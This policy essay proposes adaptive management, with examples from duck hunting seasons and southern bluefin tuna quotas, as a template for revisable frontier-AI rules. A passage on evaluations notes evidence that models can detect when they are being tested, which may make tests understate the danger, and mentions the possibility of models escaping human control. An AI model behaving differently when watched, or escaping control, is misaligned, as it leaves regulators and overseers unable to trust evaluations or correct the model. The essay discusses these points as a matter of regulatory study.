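# Adaptive management as a template for regulating frontier AI

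## What adaptive management is and why it is proposed for AI rules

Adaptive management is a way of running fisheries, forests and rivers that nobody fully understands. Managers act on the best knowledge they have, monitor the result and revise the action, repeating the cycle to reduce their uncertainty each time. Ecologists developed the method in the 1970s, and public agencies have since used it, or claimed to use it, for purposes ranging from regulating duck hunting to operating dams. Lawmakers face a related problem with artificial intelligence, because they have to write rules for the most capable models before anyone knows what the next ones will be able to do. Some of their advisers recommend rules that can change.

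In California, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, in September 2024, and in the same month asked a group of scholars how the state should proceed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared as a draft in March 2025 and in final form in June. The final version added several paragraphs on the evidence that models could help novices acquire weapons of mass destruction, or could escape human control, because that evidence had grown in the three months since the draft. It also said most experts agreed that models could not carry out multi-day programming projects on their own, a description that was out of date by the end of 2026.

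Bommasani and colleagues call the difficulty the "evidence dilemma", a term they take from an international panel of 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early, with little evidence, may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for better evidence, a sudden leap in capability may leave it no time to act.

### Origins in fisheries and forests

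Fisheries scientists faced a version of this dilemma long before. Nobody can work out from first principles how many fish can be caught from a stock each year without depleting it, and fishing continues while researchers find out. In 1957, Beverton and Holt pointed out that regulating a fishery changes it, and that these changes provide the information that research has lacked. Williams and Brown (2012), in *Adaptive Management*, a guide for the US Department of the Interior, treat this as one of the earliest statements of adaptive management.

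The name came two decades later. The ecologist C. S. Holling led a group that studied large ecosystems together with the scientists and some of the officials responsible for them. The work led to a book, Holling (1978), *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, which was the first to use the term, by his own account in Holling and Sundstrom (2015), *Adaptive Management a Personal History*. The book criticized the one-off environmental impact assessment, a long list of predicted effects that officials compile before a project and seldom consult again. *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary by IIASA, the Austrian research institute where much of the work took place, gives examples of what goes wrong. In one, Canadian foresters sprayed insecticide against the spruce budworm, which saved the trees and the jobs that depended on them. But years of spraying left the forest more vulnerable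 to outbreaks, and by then the remaining options were few and costly. Holling's group wanted managers to plan and pay for monitoring and remedies as part of the project from the start.

Carl Walters, a colleague of Holling's, developed the method's mathematics. Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, argues that research and regulation cannot be separate activities, because some questions about a managed system can't be answered without changing how it is managed. His recurring example is the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia. In records from 1939 to 1973, the number of offspring rose roughly in proportion to the number of spawning fish. Two curves fitted these data, but beyond the recorded range one bent downwards and the other kept rising. Managers could learn which was right only by letting many more fish spawn than they ever had, which would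 immediately reduce the fishing fleet's catch.

### The cycle

Williams and Brown divide adaptive management into a set-up phase and a phase that repeats. During set-up, managers and other interested parties agree on measurable objectives, a list of actions they are willing to take, and what they will monitor and how. They also write down rival models of the system, each predicting the result of each action. People who disagree about how the system works need not settle the matter first, because their differing views become the models.

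The managers then start a cycle in which they choose an action, monitor the response and compare it with what each model predicted. They put more trust in the models that came close and less in the others, and use these updated levels of trust to choose the next action.

In an invented example, a county authority manages a lake with about 10,000 perch and has always let anglers take 2,000 a year. The anglers now want 3,000. One biologist thinks the lake is crowded, so young fish will quickly replace the extra catch and next spring's count will again be 10,000. Another thinks the stock can't make up for the extra catch and expects 8,000. Both models fit the lake's history because they make the same prediction for a catch of 2,000. The authority considers the models equally likely, allows a catch of 3,000 for one season, and counts 8,500 fish the following spring.

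Its survey is rough, with a standard error of 1,000 fish. Bayes' rule says how far such a count should move the odds:

new weight of a model = (old weight × likelihood of the count under that model) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all models)

If survey errors follow a bell curve, a count of 8,500 is about 2.7 times as likely under the no-slack model as under the crowded-lake model. If the two models started with equal weight, the no-slack model now has 73 per cent. Had the authority announced beforehand that the limit would return to 2,000 if that weight passed 70 per cent, the limit would now go back without further debate. A commitment like this, made in advance and tied to a stated value, is called a trigger.

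Every few years the authority should also review the set-up, including its objectives and models. The anglers may have come to prefer a few large fish to many small ones, or neither model may be any good. Williams and Brown call this institutional or "double-loop" learning, and they want it to happen less often than the yearly cycle. If managers change the objectives as often as the actions, they can't tell which change produced which effect.

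### Active, passive, and neither

The lake authority raised the limit partly to learn from the result, which makes its policy active adaptive management. Under passive adaptive management, it would have chosen the model that looked best, used it to set the limit, and updated it as counts came in, with learning as a by-product. Passive management is cheaper and often good enough. Its weakness is that the recommended action may be the one managers have always taken. The authority could then allow 2,000 fish for decades and never learn whether the lake could sustain 3,000.

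Walters states the trade-off in a formula that control engineers also use. The value of a decision is V(t) = v(t) + V(t+1), where v(t) is this year's return and V(t+1) is the total return still obtainable from next year on. A passive manager calculates the future term as if today's best model were true. An active manager also accounts for what today's action will reveal, since better knowledge next year can improve later decisions. In this scheme, learning is valuable only if it improves decisions. If every plausible model recommends the same action, an experiment to choose between them is a waste, however large the uncertainty about everything else.

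Walters (1986), in a shorter overview also titled *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, reports that in these calculations the small, cautious adjustments administrators instinctively prefer are usually a poor compromise. Their effects are lost in the background noise, so managers learn almost nothing from them, and they still annoy the people who have to comply. Over the long run, managers do better either to leave the policy alone or to make a change large enough to have a detectable effect but not so large that it endangers the stock.

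Sources disagree about whether trial and error counts as adaptive management. Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, include it alongside the passive and active forms. Williams and Brown exclude it, for what seems a good reason. A manager who tries one thing and then another has recorded no prediction, and so learns little from a failure about what to do next. If the lake authority had worked that way, a count of 8,500 might have meant overfishing, a cold spring or a bad survey.

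A plain promise to review the rule later is weaker still, because it does not commit anyone to measure anything or to act if the results are bad. In a follow-up article, also titled *Adaptive Management*, Williams and Brown (2013) observe that many managers believe they are practising the method because they do some monitoring. The legal scholars Ruhl and Fischman call plans that merely promise to adjust "AM-lite", and such plans are a good part of the reason the method has had few successes.

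### When the method fits

Writers on adaptive management recommend it only for some problems. Williams and Brown say it requires a decision that cannot wait, measurable objectives, a real chance to apply what managers learn, monitoring that can reduce the uncertainty, and a lasting commitment from the parties. Combined with Walters's analysis, these conditions give five practical tests.

Adaptive management requires a decision that recurs, because lessons from one decision can only improve later ones. The lake authority can use what it learns this spring when it sets another limit next spring.

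Adaptive management requires monitoring that can reduce the uncertainty that matters. Some uncertainty, such as how the weather will vary, remains however much managers monitor. Adaptive management is meant to reduce what Williams and Brown call structural uncertainty, which is ignorance or disagreement about how the system responds to managers' actions.

Managers also need control over the action they are testing. A regulator seldom acts on a fish stock directly; it issues a rule, which people obey to varying degrees. If anglers on the invented lake had taken 5,000 perch without the authority's knowledge, it would have drawn its conclusion from an experiment that had not been carried out as planned.

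Adaptive management requires that mistakes be reversible. Walters describes two models of a fish stock that give the same best number of spawners, but one also predicts permanent collapse if numbers ever fall very low. He writes that a manager may be curious which model is right but has no business running the experiment. He would probe in a risky direction only where managers could quickly detect a mistake and quickly recover from it. Politics can also make a choice permanent. In IIASA's example, engineers diverted the Santee River into Charleston Harbor and made the harbour's silt problem worse. The project also generates electricity, which made it politically impractical to send the river back.

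The last test is whether feedback arrives before the next decision and before serious harm. Salmon that spawn in the Fraser produce a catch that can be counted four years later, so each lesson about them takes at least that long. The key quantity is the lead time, which is how long managers need to detect a change, decide, and put a response in place before the damage occurs. Lead time matters more when the system is drifting because, as Walters notes, old data then lose their value, and uncertainty about a system that managers hold steady will grow from year to year.

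Williams and Brown accept that a non-adaptive approach may be more useful and cheaper when these tests are not met, but they still advise managers to stay flexible enough to change course.

### Frontier models and what a regulator can observe

In AI regulation, the equivalent of the fish stock is a set of products that companies replace every few months. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that a developer trains using very large amounts of data and computing power, and on which other firms build applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 among their examples, but none of these is at the frontier in late 2026.

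Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, are the nearest equivalent to a fish count. Evaluators may give a model exam questions, ask it to find flaws in software, or study whether novices get further with a dangerous task when the model helps them. By 2025, o3 was outperforming 94 per cent of expert virologists on a virology test. Developers compare such results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Some also set an earlier mark as a leading indicator, to warn them that a model is approaching the threshold. Google reported in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning mark for help with cyberattacks. Google thought revisions of the model might, within a few months, reach the critical level, at which a model cuts the resources needed for a serious attack by a factor of ten.

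Bommasani and colleagues call evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc" and warn that scores on exams written for people may poorly predict what a model does in use. They also cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so tests may understate the danger.

Much of this information comes from the companies, which raises the problem of institutional capture. A regulator, or the process it runs, is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. This can happen without bribery, because the regulated firms have the data and expertise and attend every meeting. Adaptive management is exposed to capture by design because it involves interested parties in setting the objectives and interpreting the results, and gives them another chance to press their case at each revision. Bommasani and colleagues point to a cruder failure under an earlier AI law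 in New York. Companies decided for themselves whether the law covered them, and many did not comply at all.

### The call for rules that can change

The California report is the fullest recent statement of the case for revisable AI rules, and its proposal centres on thresholds. A threshold is a simple test for who has to comply. The regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value, and whoever exceeds it takes on extra duties. Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible quantities into properties of the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of building the model, the model's measured abilities, and its impact once in use. A developer can estimate cost before training begins, but evaluators can measure abilities only once the model exists, and impact can be observed only after release.

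Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to decide which models their rules cover. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Training compute is available early, but it becomes less useful over time because better algorithms extract more ability from the same number of operations, and because developers have begun to spend more of their computing power on running models rather than training them. Bommasani and colleagues would use it, if at all, as a simple first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

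In their eighth principle, they therefore write that policymakers should make sure mechanisms exist to adapt thresholds over time, including by "revising or replacing metrics if needed". Elsewhere they ask for thresholds that are "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification". Raising the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ is like changing the catch limit on the lake, but replacing compute with another measure is a larger change because it means revisiting the set-up. The group endorsed no particular bill, so whoever drafts the law must decide who may make such changes, how often, and on what evidence.

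The group received more than 60 comments on its draft from universities, companies and civil society. Commenters disagreed about whether compute thresholds were worth having, but the many who wrote about adaptive thresholds agreed that thresholds could not stay fixed.

The same report proposes a way to handle the monitoring half of the cycle. Government would collect reports of harm from AI systems already in use, as aviation and vaccine regulators do in their fields. Reporting would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. The list of reportable harms would start short and tightly defined, so that trivial cases don't obscure important ones. The responsible agency would review the reports as they accumulate and revise the list based on what it finds.

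## Duck hunting seasons: rules updated every year by competing models

Mallards make up a large share of the ducks that American hunters shoot. Since 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service, the federal agency responsible for migratory birds, has set duck seasons through a programme called Adaptive Harvest Management. Williams and Brown count few successes for adaptive management, but they include this programme among them.

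Johnson and Williams (1999), in *Protocol and Practice in the Adaptive Management of Waterfowl Harvests*, describe earlier duck management as successful in its way but lacking a well-defined objective. It also ignored uncertainty about what a rule would do, and managers made poor use of the rules as a way to learn. Adaptive management replaced it soon after a political controversy in 1994, according to the Harvest Management Working Group's *2023 Annual Meeting Report* (2024). The group's members are federal, state and Canadian representatives who look after the programme's science.

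### One year of the cycle

Each May, pilot-biologists fly over breeding grounds in the northern United States and Canada, counting ducks and the ponds they breed around. The US Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), which set out the choice for the 2025 season, reports a 2024 estimate of 6.61 million mallards in the mid-continent population, with a standard error of 0.25 million, and 5.16 million ponds. Later in the summer, crews put numbered leg bands on ducks, and hunters who shoot a banded bird are asked to report it. Many don't, so the Service also runs studies with reward bands to estimate how many bands go unreported. It uses the returns to work out what share of the mallards hunters killed.

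The counts then go into models of the population. The programme began with four models, one for each combination of views on two questions that divided biologists. The first was whether hunting deaths are additive, meaning that a duck shot in November is one duck fewer in spring, or compensatory, meaning that many of the ducks shot would have died over the winter anyway and the survivors do better with fewer competitors. The second was whether mallards raise far fewer young when the breeding grounds are crowded (strong density dependence) or only slightly fewer (weak).

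The Service chooses between restrictive, moderate and liberal season packages, or closes the season. In the Mississippi Flyway, one of the four migration routes by which it administers hunting, a restrictive season lasts 30 days with a limit of three ducks a day. A moderate season lasts 45 days and a liberal one 60, both with a limit of six. The Service expects hunters to kill 5.5 per cent of adult male mid-continent mallards under the restrictive package, 9.4 per cent under the moderate and 11.1 per cent under the liberal. It has deliberately kept the options almost unchanged since 1997. The US Fish and Wildlife Service (2000) called a set of options that stays fixed for an extended period a "critical need", since managers who keep changing the options cannot observe the same one repeatedly.

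For mid-continent mallards, the objective is to maximize the total long-term harvest. This protects the ducks as well as the hunters, because a population wiped out by hunting this year would provide no harvest in later years.

From these parts the Service computes a table. For every combination of mallards and ponds, a program finds the package with the best expected long-run harvest, allowing for chance variation in weather and hunting and for uncertainty about the population models. This is an extract from the table for the 2025 season in the Mississippi and Central Flyways, which assumes that the 2024 season was liberal:

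| Mallards (millions) | 3 million ponds | 4 million ponds | 5 million ponds | 6 million ponds | 7 million ponds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 or more | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal |
| 5.5 | Restrictive | Moderate | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal |
| 5.0 | Restrictive | Restrictive | Moderate | Liberal | Liberal |
| 4.5 | Closed | Restrictive | Restrictive | Restrictive | Liberal |
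| 4.0 | Closed | Closed | Closed | Restrictive | Restrictive |

The 2024 count of 6.61 million mallards fell in the table's top row, so the choice was the liberal season. The table is in effect a full set of triggers, and the rules tighten quickly as mallard numbers fall. With five million ponds, a drop from 5.25 million mallards to 4 million changes the season from liberal to closed.

State agencies still make recommendations and the public can still comment before the Service adopts a season, which takes time. Under a schedule adopted after an environmental review in 2013, the Service decides each autumn on the following year's season, so it used the May 2024 duck count to set the season that opened in autumn 2025. The Service's simulations suggested that this delay would do little harm on average. But most of the breakout groups at the working group's 2023 meeting wanted to go back to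 setting each season after the same year's spring survey.

### The learning step

After choosing a season, the Service records each model's prediction for the next spring's count. When the count comes in, the Service updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule, as in the example of the invented lake. It multiplies each model's old weight by the likelihood of the count under that model, then scales the results so that they add up to one.

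Suppose there are only two models, which agree about reproduction but disagree about hunting deaths. They start with equal weight, and forecasts typically miss the count by half a million birds. All the numbers are invented. The likelihoods are scaled so that a perfect forecast would score 1.

| | Additive model | Compensatory model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Forecast for year 1 | 8.0 million | 8.6 million |
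| Likelihood of the count, 8.1 million | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Weight after year 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Forecast for year 2 | 7.6 million | 8.3 million |
| Likelihood of the count, 8.2 million | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Weight after year 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The first count supports the additive model and the second supports its rival, so after two years the weights are close to where they started. This is normal when the forecasts are close together and the count is imprecise. The managers can still use the weights to set a season before the disagreement is resolved. After year 1, for example, they would plan on an average of the two forecasts, weighted 62 to 38, which is about 7.9 million ducks.

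### What the weights have shown since 1995

The Service's four models each started with a weight of 25 per cent. Johnson (2011) reports in *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* that by 2007 the weights favoured additive hunting deaths over compensatory ones, and weak density dependence over strong. Both shifts support caution, since they imply that ducks lost to hunters are harder to replace. The resulting policy was more conservative than in the programme's early years. However, the evidence did not accumulate continuously, because the Service extensively revised the models in 2002.

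In 2022 the Service replaced its separate models for mid-continent mallards with a single model. Every year it re-estimates the strength of each effect in that model from the counts, the bands and the ages of the ducks shot. The model allows for answers between the two original positions, and the estimates now fall there. On the 2024 figures, about 76 per cent of adult males would survive a year without hunting, and about 69 per cent would survive a year with a liberal season. If every hunting death were additional, about 66 per cent would survive, so a liberal season lowers adult male survival by roughly two-thirds as much as the additive position implies.

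### Why it worked

The programme's main achievement was to separate people's goals from their predictions. A state biologist who thought hunting was harmless and a federal biologist who thought it was harmful could both accept the goal of a large long-term harvest. Their disagreement was then about forecasts, and the next spring's duck count could help settle it.

The programme's objective had to be revisited over time. In 1999 Johnson and Williams thought unresolved value judgements, such as how to share the harvest, were the greatest threat to the programme. In 2003 the Flyway Councils, which represent the state wildlife agencies, asked the Service to rule out closed seasons whenever there were at least 5.5 million mallards. The Service agreed after its analysis suggested that closures above that level were unnecessary for a sustainable harvest. When it later redrew the boundaries of the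 population, it first converted the limit to 5.25 million, but this would have made closures 70 per cent more frequent. It settled on 4.75 million, which kept their expected frequency about the same. These choices depended partly on how much hunters dislike a closed season, and the Service made them openly, as changes to the objective. In *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, a review of the first twenty years, Johnson, Boomer, Williams and colleagues (2015) conclude that the programme greatly increased awareness of social values, trade-offs and attitudes to risk in setting the rules. They add that managers will have to pay attention to how society values waterfowl and how that changes.

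The law also helped, by giving hunters and state agencies a strong reason to want a decision on time. The Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918 requires the federal government to determine when hunting is compatible with the treaties that protect the birds. Until 2026 the Service did this through regulations that expired at the end of each season. If it failed to issue new ones, nobody could hunt, and hunting migratory birds generates about $2.7 billion of economic activity a year.

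Government biologists do most of the counting, and the spring survey does not depend on what hunters choose to report. Mistakes are also reversible, because mallards breed every year and regulators can follow a bad season with a stricter one. The mid-continent population rose from 6.3 million in 1993 to 11.1 million in 1999.

### Liberal seasons nearly every year

The obvious criticism is that the programme has seldom had to change the rules. Its records of harvest rates for mid-continent mallards from 1998 to 2023 all come from liberal seasons, and in 2024 the Service wrote that it had no experience yet with the moderate and restrictive packages. Its forecasts for those packages rest on older data and assumptions. In a podcast, Ducks Unlimited (2025), a wetland conservation group with strong support among hunters, asked whether the programme is "really as adaptive as it sounds".

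Repeating one action limits what anyone can learn about the others. In 2002 the Service let the moderate and liberal seasons open about a week earlier and close about a week later. It had expected the longer window to raise the share of mallards shot by about 15 per cent. It now estimates the increase at about 4 per cent, but warns against relying on that figure because a reliable estimate would need controls and random selection of the places where the change applied. On the Pacific coast, it found no relationship between the strictness of past rules and the share of mallards shot, but it couldn't rule out that changes in its own methods had hidden one.

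Defenders of the programme can reasonably reply that an experiment would have meant shortening seasons for hunters while ducks were plentiful, to gain knowledge of modest value. Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky (2002), in *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests*, compared the programme, which is a passive form of adaptive management, with an active version. They expected the passive version to do nearly as well, given the models, the objective and the packages available. Managers were also following the table when they set liberal seasons, since counts were high enough for it to prescribe them.

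Scaup, a group of diving ducks, are regulated by the same process but have their own model and table, which prescribed a restrictive season for both 2024 and 2025. The Mississippi Flyway's representatives told the Harvest Management Working Group that they were dissatisfied with this strategy, arguing that hunters kill too few scaup to warrant the restriction. The process can therefore produce restrictions that states oppose. The mallard rule affects many more hunters, and whether it would survive the same pressure is untested. Looking back in 2023, some members of the working group thought that more research and experimentation might have been warranted.

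Another concern is that rebuilding a model can change a rule far more than a year's data can, and it gives the parties much more to argue about. This happened with pintails. The 2023 survey counted 2.22 million of these ducks, and the US Fish and Wildlife Service's old strategy set a limit of one a day for the 2024 season. A year later the count was down to 1.97 million, but a new strategy raised the limit to three because, under a new model, a three-bird limit reduces the population much less than managers had thought. The new model may well be better, and it took years of joint work, but the Pacific Flyway had wanted the three-bird option and the Mississippi Flyway had opposed it while pintails were near a record low.

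### Two springs without a survey

The pandemic cancelled the breeding survey in 2020, and in 2021 crews covered only some areas, including most of Alaska. The Service replaced the missing mid-continent counts with its models' predictions, informed by the harvest data still coming in.

This kept the table usable, but managers can't test a model against its own prediction. If the second count had been missing in the invented example, the weights would have stayed at 62 and 38. The managers would also have learned less from the next comparison, because it would have started from a guess about how many ducks there were. For the real mallards, the Service's 2020 estimate has a standard error of 0.77 million, compared with 0.29 million for the 2019 survey.

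The models also could not reveal the 2021 drought. To forecast ponds, the Service takes the previous year's number and moves it about halfway back towards the long-run average of 5.06 million, which is sensible in an ordinary year but not in a drought. Biologists in the Mississippi Flyway doubted that the 2022–23 season should be liberal, but they found that the rules for changing a season already set were vague. The 2013 review allowed changes in "extreme situations" without defining the term, and the joint effort it called for to define it had never begun. Federal officials indicated that they could consider only a complete closure, not a shorter season.

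The season stayed liberal. Mallards numbered 7.4 million in the 2022 survey, about 1.4 million below the Service's present estimate for 2021, and 6.2 million in 2023. The missing data probably did not lead to a wrong choice by the programme's own standard. Two standard errors below the 2021 estimate is still more than 7 million mallards, well inside the liberal part of the 2025 table. The programme got through two years without a survey because there were 9.7 million ducks at the start. With 5.5 million, the same range of error would have covered every option from a liberal season to a closed one.

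### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The population is now much closer to that range. In spring 2025 survey crews found dry wetlands across much of the prairie, and talk of restrictive seasons followed (Outdoor News, 2025). The 2026 survey counted 5.9 million mallards in the traditional survey area, which differs slightly from the mid-continent range. That was 11 per cent fewer than in 2025 and the lowest figure in 33 years, according to Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026), so it is also the lowest since the programme began. The number of ponds had risen by 14 per cent but was still below average.

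The outlook for 2027–28 is nonetheless another liberal season in all four flyways. Panellists in Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* attributed the decline to drought and the loss of wetlands rather than to hunting rules. Under all the models, current harvests are sustainable. Under the 2025 table, 5.9 million mallards would still mean a liberal season in all but the driest springs. A further drop of half a million, with only four million ponds, would mean a moderate season, which the programme has never used on these birds and could then test.

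It may have to do so with worse data. By the end of 2023 the survey branch's operating budget was 21 per cent lower than in 2015, and the Service had about half as many pilots as seven or eight years earlier. The branch was one crew short of a full survey and had almost no backup if a pilot fell ill. At the 2023 meeting, Scott Boomer, who coordinates the working group, and Fred Johnson described an "emerging crisis" in which the programme had grown rigid and vulnerable to shocks. Participants listed annual monitoring among the things they would not give up. Some regretted that the Service had never tied its budget more explicitly to its monitoring commitments.

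In August 2026 the Service published *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026), a final rule that ends the yearly rulemaking. A memorandum will now set the limits for three years at a time, though the Service says it will still survey and make harvest decisions every year, and will update the memorandum early if its tables indicate a change. The Service had a fair reason to replace the old process, which took at least four official publications a year. Over eight seasons, the last publication appeared on average seven days before hunting began. But hunting no longer depends on a new regulation every year, so a late or missing decision affects hunters less than it did. The yearly review therefore relies more on the Service keeping its word and on Congress funding the survey planes.

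The duck programme shows that a rule can change with the evidence, without a new political fight each time, if the parties first agree on an objective and a set of possible actions and then use an independent count to judge between their rival forecasts. The count has to be paid for every year, even when it changes nothing, and managers will still know little about actions they have never taken.

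## Southern bluefin tuna: a catch rule tested in simulation and undermined by false reports

Southern bluefin tuna range across most of the southern oceans and can live for decades. American officials count mallards themselves, but for much of the tuna fishery's history, the main evidence of how many fish there were came from the logbooks of the boats that caught them.

Commercial fishing for the species began in the 1950s, and Japan became the main market. Australia, Japan and New Zealand introduced catch limits in 1985, cut them by about half for 1989, and founded the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) in 1993. *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck and Davies, 2008) reports that the commission could not agree on a total quota in any year from 1998 to 2003. Japan unilaterally raised its catch in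 1998 and 1999 for what it called an experimental fishing programme.

CCSBT later said the problem was that scientists were unsure how many fish there were and how fast the stock could recover, and disagreed about how to find out. The members also had no agreed way to turn scientific advice into a quota. In 2001 they decided to develop a management procedure, a formula for calculating the quota from specified monitoring data. They would argue about the formula once, before anyone knew who would benefit from the next data, instead of arguing about every quota.

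### Testing a rule before using it

Members compared the formulas using management strategy evaluation, which tests them on a computer. They could not try them at sea, because the fish mature late and a bad formula could do years of damage before anyone noticed.

Scientists first build a set of simulated fisheries, called operating models. Each reproduces the known history of the real fishery but uses different assumptions, for example about how many young fish survive. Together, the models should cover the range of plausible assumptions.

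The scientists then run each candidate formula in every simulated fishery. Each year, the program generates the data that real monitoring would produce, including errors, and the formula converts them into a quota. The formula never receives the true number of fish. Simulated boats take their catch, the surviving fish breed, and the next year begins. Each run covers decades, and the program repeats it many times with different random variation in breeding and measurement.

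Finally, the scientists compare the formulas on results that members care about, such as the size of the catch and the chance of rebuilding the stock by a given date. With invented numbers, the chances of rebuilding might look like this:

| Simulated fishery | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' best guess | 90% | 75% |
| Few young fish survive | 45% | 65% |
| Boats take more than they report | 30% | 60% |

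Formula A is better if the best guess is right, but formula B has a more than 50 per cent chance in every row. Members who insist on at least 50 per cent would choose B, even if they disagreed about which row describes the real ocean.

The duck programme adjusts the weight it gives each rival model as counts come in, whereas the tuna formula stays fixed between reviews. The formula's safety therefore depends on how thorough the simulations were, and the test results no longer apply if something goes wrong that nobody simulated.

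### The first rule and the missing tuna

The scientific committee recommended a formula in 2005, after five special workshops. According to CCSBT's *Management Procedure*, a paper for that October's meeting, the recommendation included an immediate cut of 5,000 tonnes in 2006 or 7,160 tonnes in 2007. The members could not agree on a cut. Japan for Sustainability's *No Agreement Reached on Southern Bluefin Tuna Catch Reduction* (2006) reports that they decided only to keep the 2006 catch at or below the previous year's 14,080 tonnes. Polacheck and Davies describe the formula as "adopted but not implemented". Within a year, the data behind it were no longer credible.

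Suspicions began in the early 1990s, soon after the quotas started to restrict Japan's longline fleet, whose boats set lines with thousands of hooks. In December 1996 a surveillance flight found at least 50 longliners in a prime fishing area that the Japanese government had closed. Observers identified 40 as Japanese. Someone then noticed that Japanese fish markets seemed to be selling more southern bluefin than the quotas allowed, but the first analysis of the market figures was withdrawn over doubts about their reliability.

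In 2005 the Australian tuna industry produced further evidence, and the Australian government commissioned an independent analysis of Japanese auction records. The analysis also suggested that sales had exceeded the official catch for years. Australia and Japan then agreed to an independent review, which reported in 2006.

The reviewers had to allow for fish that were sold twice, kept frozen for years, or bought by supermarkets without going through an auction. They disagreed on some details and gave two sets of estimates, but both showed a very large gap. Polacheck and Davies put the gap at about 178,000 tonnes from 1985 to 2005, more than twelve times the catch limit for 2006. From 1990 on, the total unreported catch exceeded Japan's total reported catch.

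The market figures could not show which boats had caught the fish. The Commission's scientists assumed that Japanese longliners had taken a significant share. Japan admitted to much less, reporting in CCSBT's *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2006 Fishing Season* that it had exceeded its 2005 allocation of 6,065 tonnes by 1,790 tonnes. In October 2006 it accepted a quota of 3,000 tonnes a year for five years, according to The Japan Times' *Tuna shortage to hit next year*. Australia kept its quota of 5,265 tonnes, although a second review had examined whether its tuna farms also concealed excess catch.

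### How false reports damaged the science

The formula depended on the catch rate, the number of tuna that longliners caught per thousand hooks. A falling rate suggests that fish are becoming scarce. If a crew caught ten tuna and logged five, the recorded rate would be half the true one. If it left whole trips out of its log, the recorded rate could still be accurate, but scientists would underestimate the total catch.

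The scientists could not establish whether boats had under-recorded the catch from fishing they logged or had caught the missing fish in fishing they never logged. Boats with observers logged catch rates similar to those of boats without them, which is evidence against simple under-recording. At most 36 per cent of the days on which registered boats could have fished fell within the official season, so they had plenty of time to fish outside it. The committee thought it most realistic that between a quarter and three-quarters of the missing fish came from logged fishing.

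This also damaged the simulations, because the scientists had fitted their operating models to the same catch-rate history. They had known since 1996 that the true catch was a major uncertainty, and some had tried including higher catches in their stock assessments. The subject was so sensitive that the committee could never agree on a figure. The members whose fleets were under suspicion took part in deciding which uncertainties to take seriously.

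### New sources of data

CCSBT now corrects the old catch rates by assuming that a quarter of the unreported fish came from logged fishing. This raises the recorded rate for 1994 by 44 per cent. The Commission has also added data sources that do not depend on crews' records.

The first was an aerial survey of young tuna in the Great Australian Bight, off southern Australia. Gene tagging replaced it after the survey ended in 2017. Scientists take a tiny tissue sample from two-year-old fish and release them, then sample three-year-olds from the following year's catch and look for matching DNA. In 2017 they sampled and released 6,480 fish. Among 11,932 fish caught a year later they found 67 matches. The estimate follows from a simple proportion:

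number of two-year-olds = 6,480 × 11,932 ÷ 67 ≈ 1.15 million

Scientists estimate the number of adults using a method called close-kin mark-recapture. They compare the DNA of adults landed in Indonesia with that of young fish caught off Australia to find parents and their offspring, and they also look for half-siblings among the young fish. The fewer adults there are, the more often two sampled fish are related. A company that under-reports its catch does not change the DNA of the sampled fish.

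Checks on the catch also became stricter. Japan gave each vessel its own quota from 2006 and began tagging the fish. By 2013, according to ASBTIA, the Australian tuna industry's association, every southern bluefin caught in any member country had to carry a numbered tag.

Clarke (2022), in *Verification of All Members' Catch through Monitoring of Southern Bluefin Tuna Product*, concluded that the market check which exposed the false reports could no longer reliably verify catches, even for Japan. Trade had shifted between sales channels, but several important assumptions in the formula had not changed since 2006. Realistic changes to the assumptions could move the result by 2,000 to 5,000 tonnes, when Japan's whole quota was about 6,200 tonnes.

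### The rules of 2011 and 2019

The Commission adopted a working formula, the Bali Procedure, in 2011. By then the spawning stock had fallen to between 3 and 7 per cent of its original size, according to CCSBT's *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure*, and the members aimed to rebuild it to 20 per cent by 2035. The formula used the aerial survey and the Japanese longline catch rate. When the survey ended, the Commission had to replace the formula, and it adopted the Cape Town Procedure in 2019. The members now aim for an even chance that the stock will exceed 30 per cent of its original reproductive capacity by 2035.

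The Cape Town formula has three inputs:

new quota = old quota × (1 + catch-rate adjustment + close-kin adjustment) × gene-tagging multiplier

The catch-rate adjustment uses a four-year average and is zero while that average stays within a set band. The close-kin adjustment is positive if adult numbers are growing fast enough to meet the target and negative otherwise. Both adjustments weaken as the stock approaches the target, so that quotas stabilize.

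For gene tagging, the formula uses a weighted average of up to five years of estimates. The multiplier is 1, meaning no change, when the average is between 1 million and 2.6 million two-year-olds. Outside that range, the formula is designed to cut the quota more sharply than it raises it. An average 20 per cent below the lower bound would reduce the quota by 28 per cent, while one 20 per cent above the upper bound would raise it by 5 per cent.

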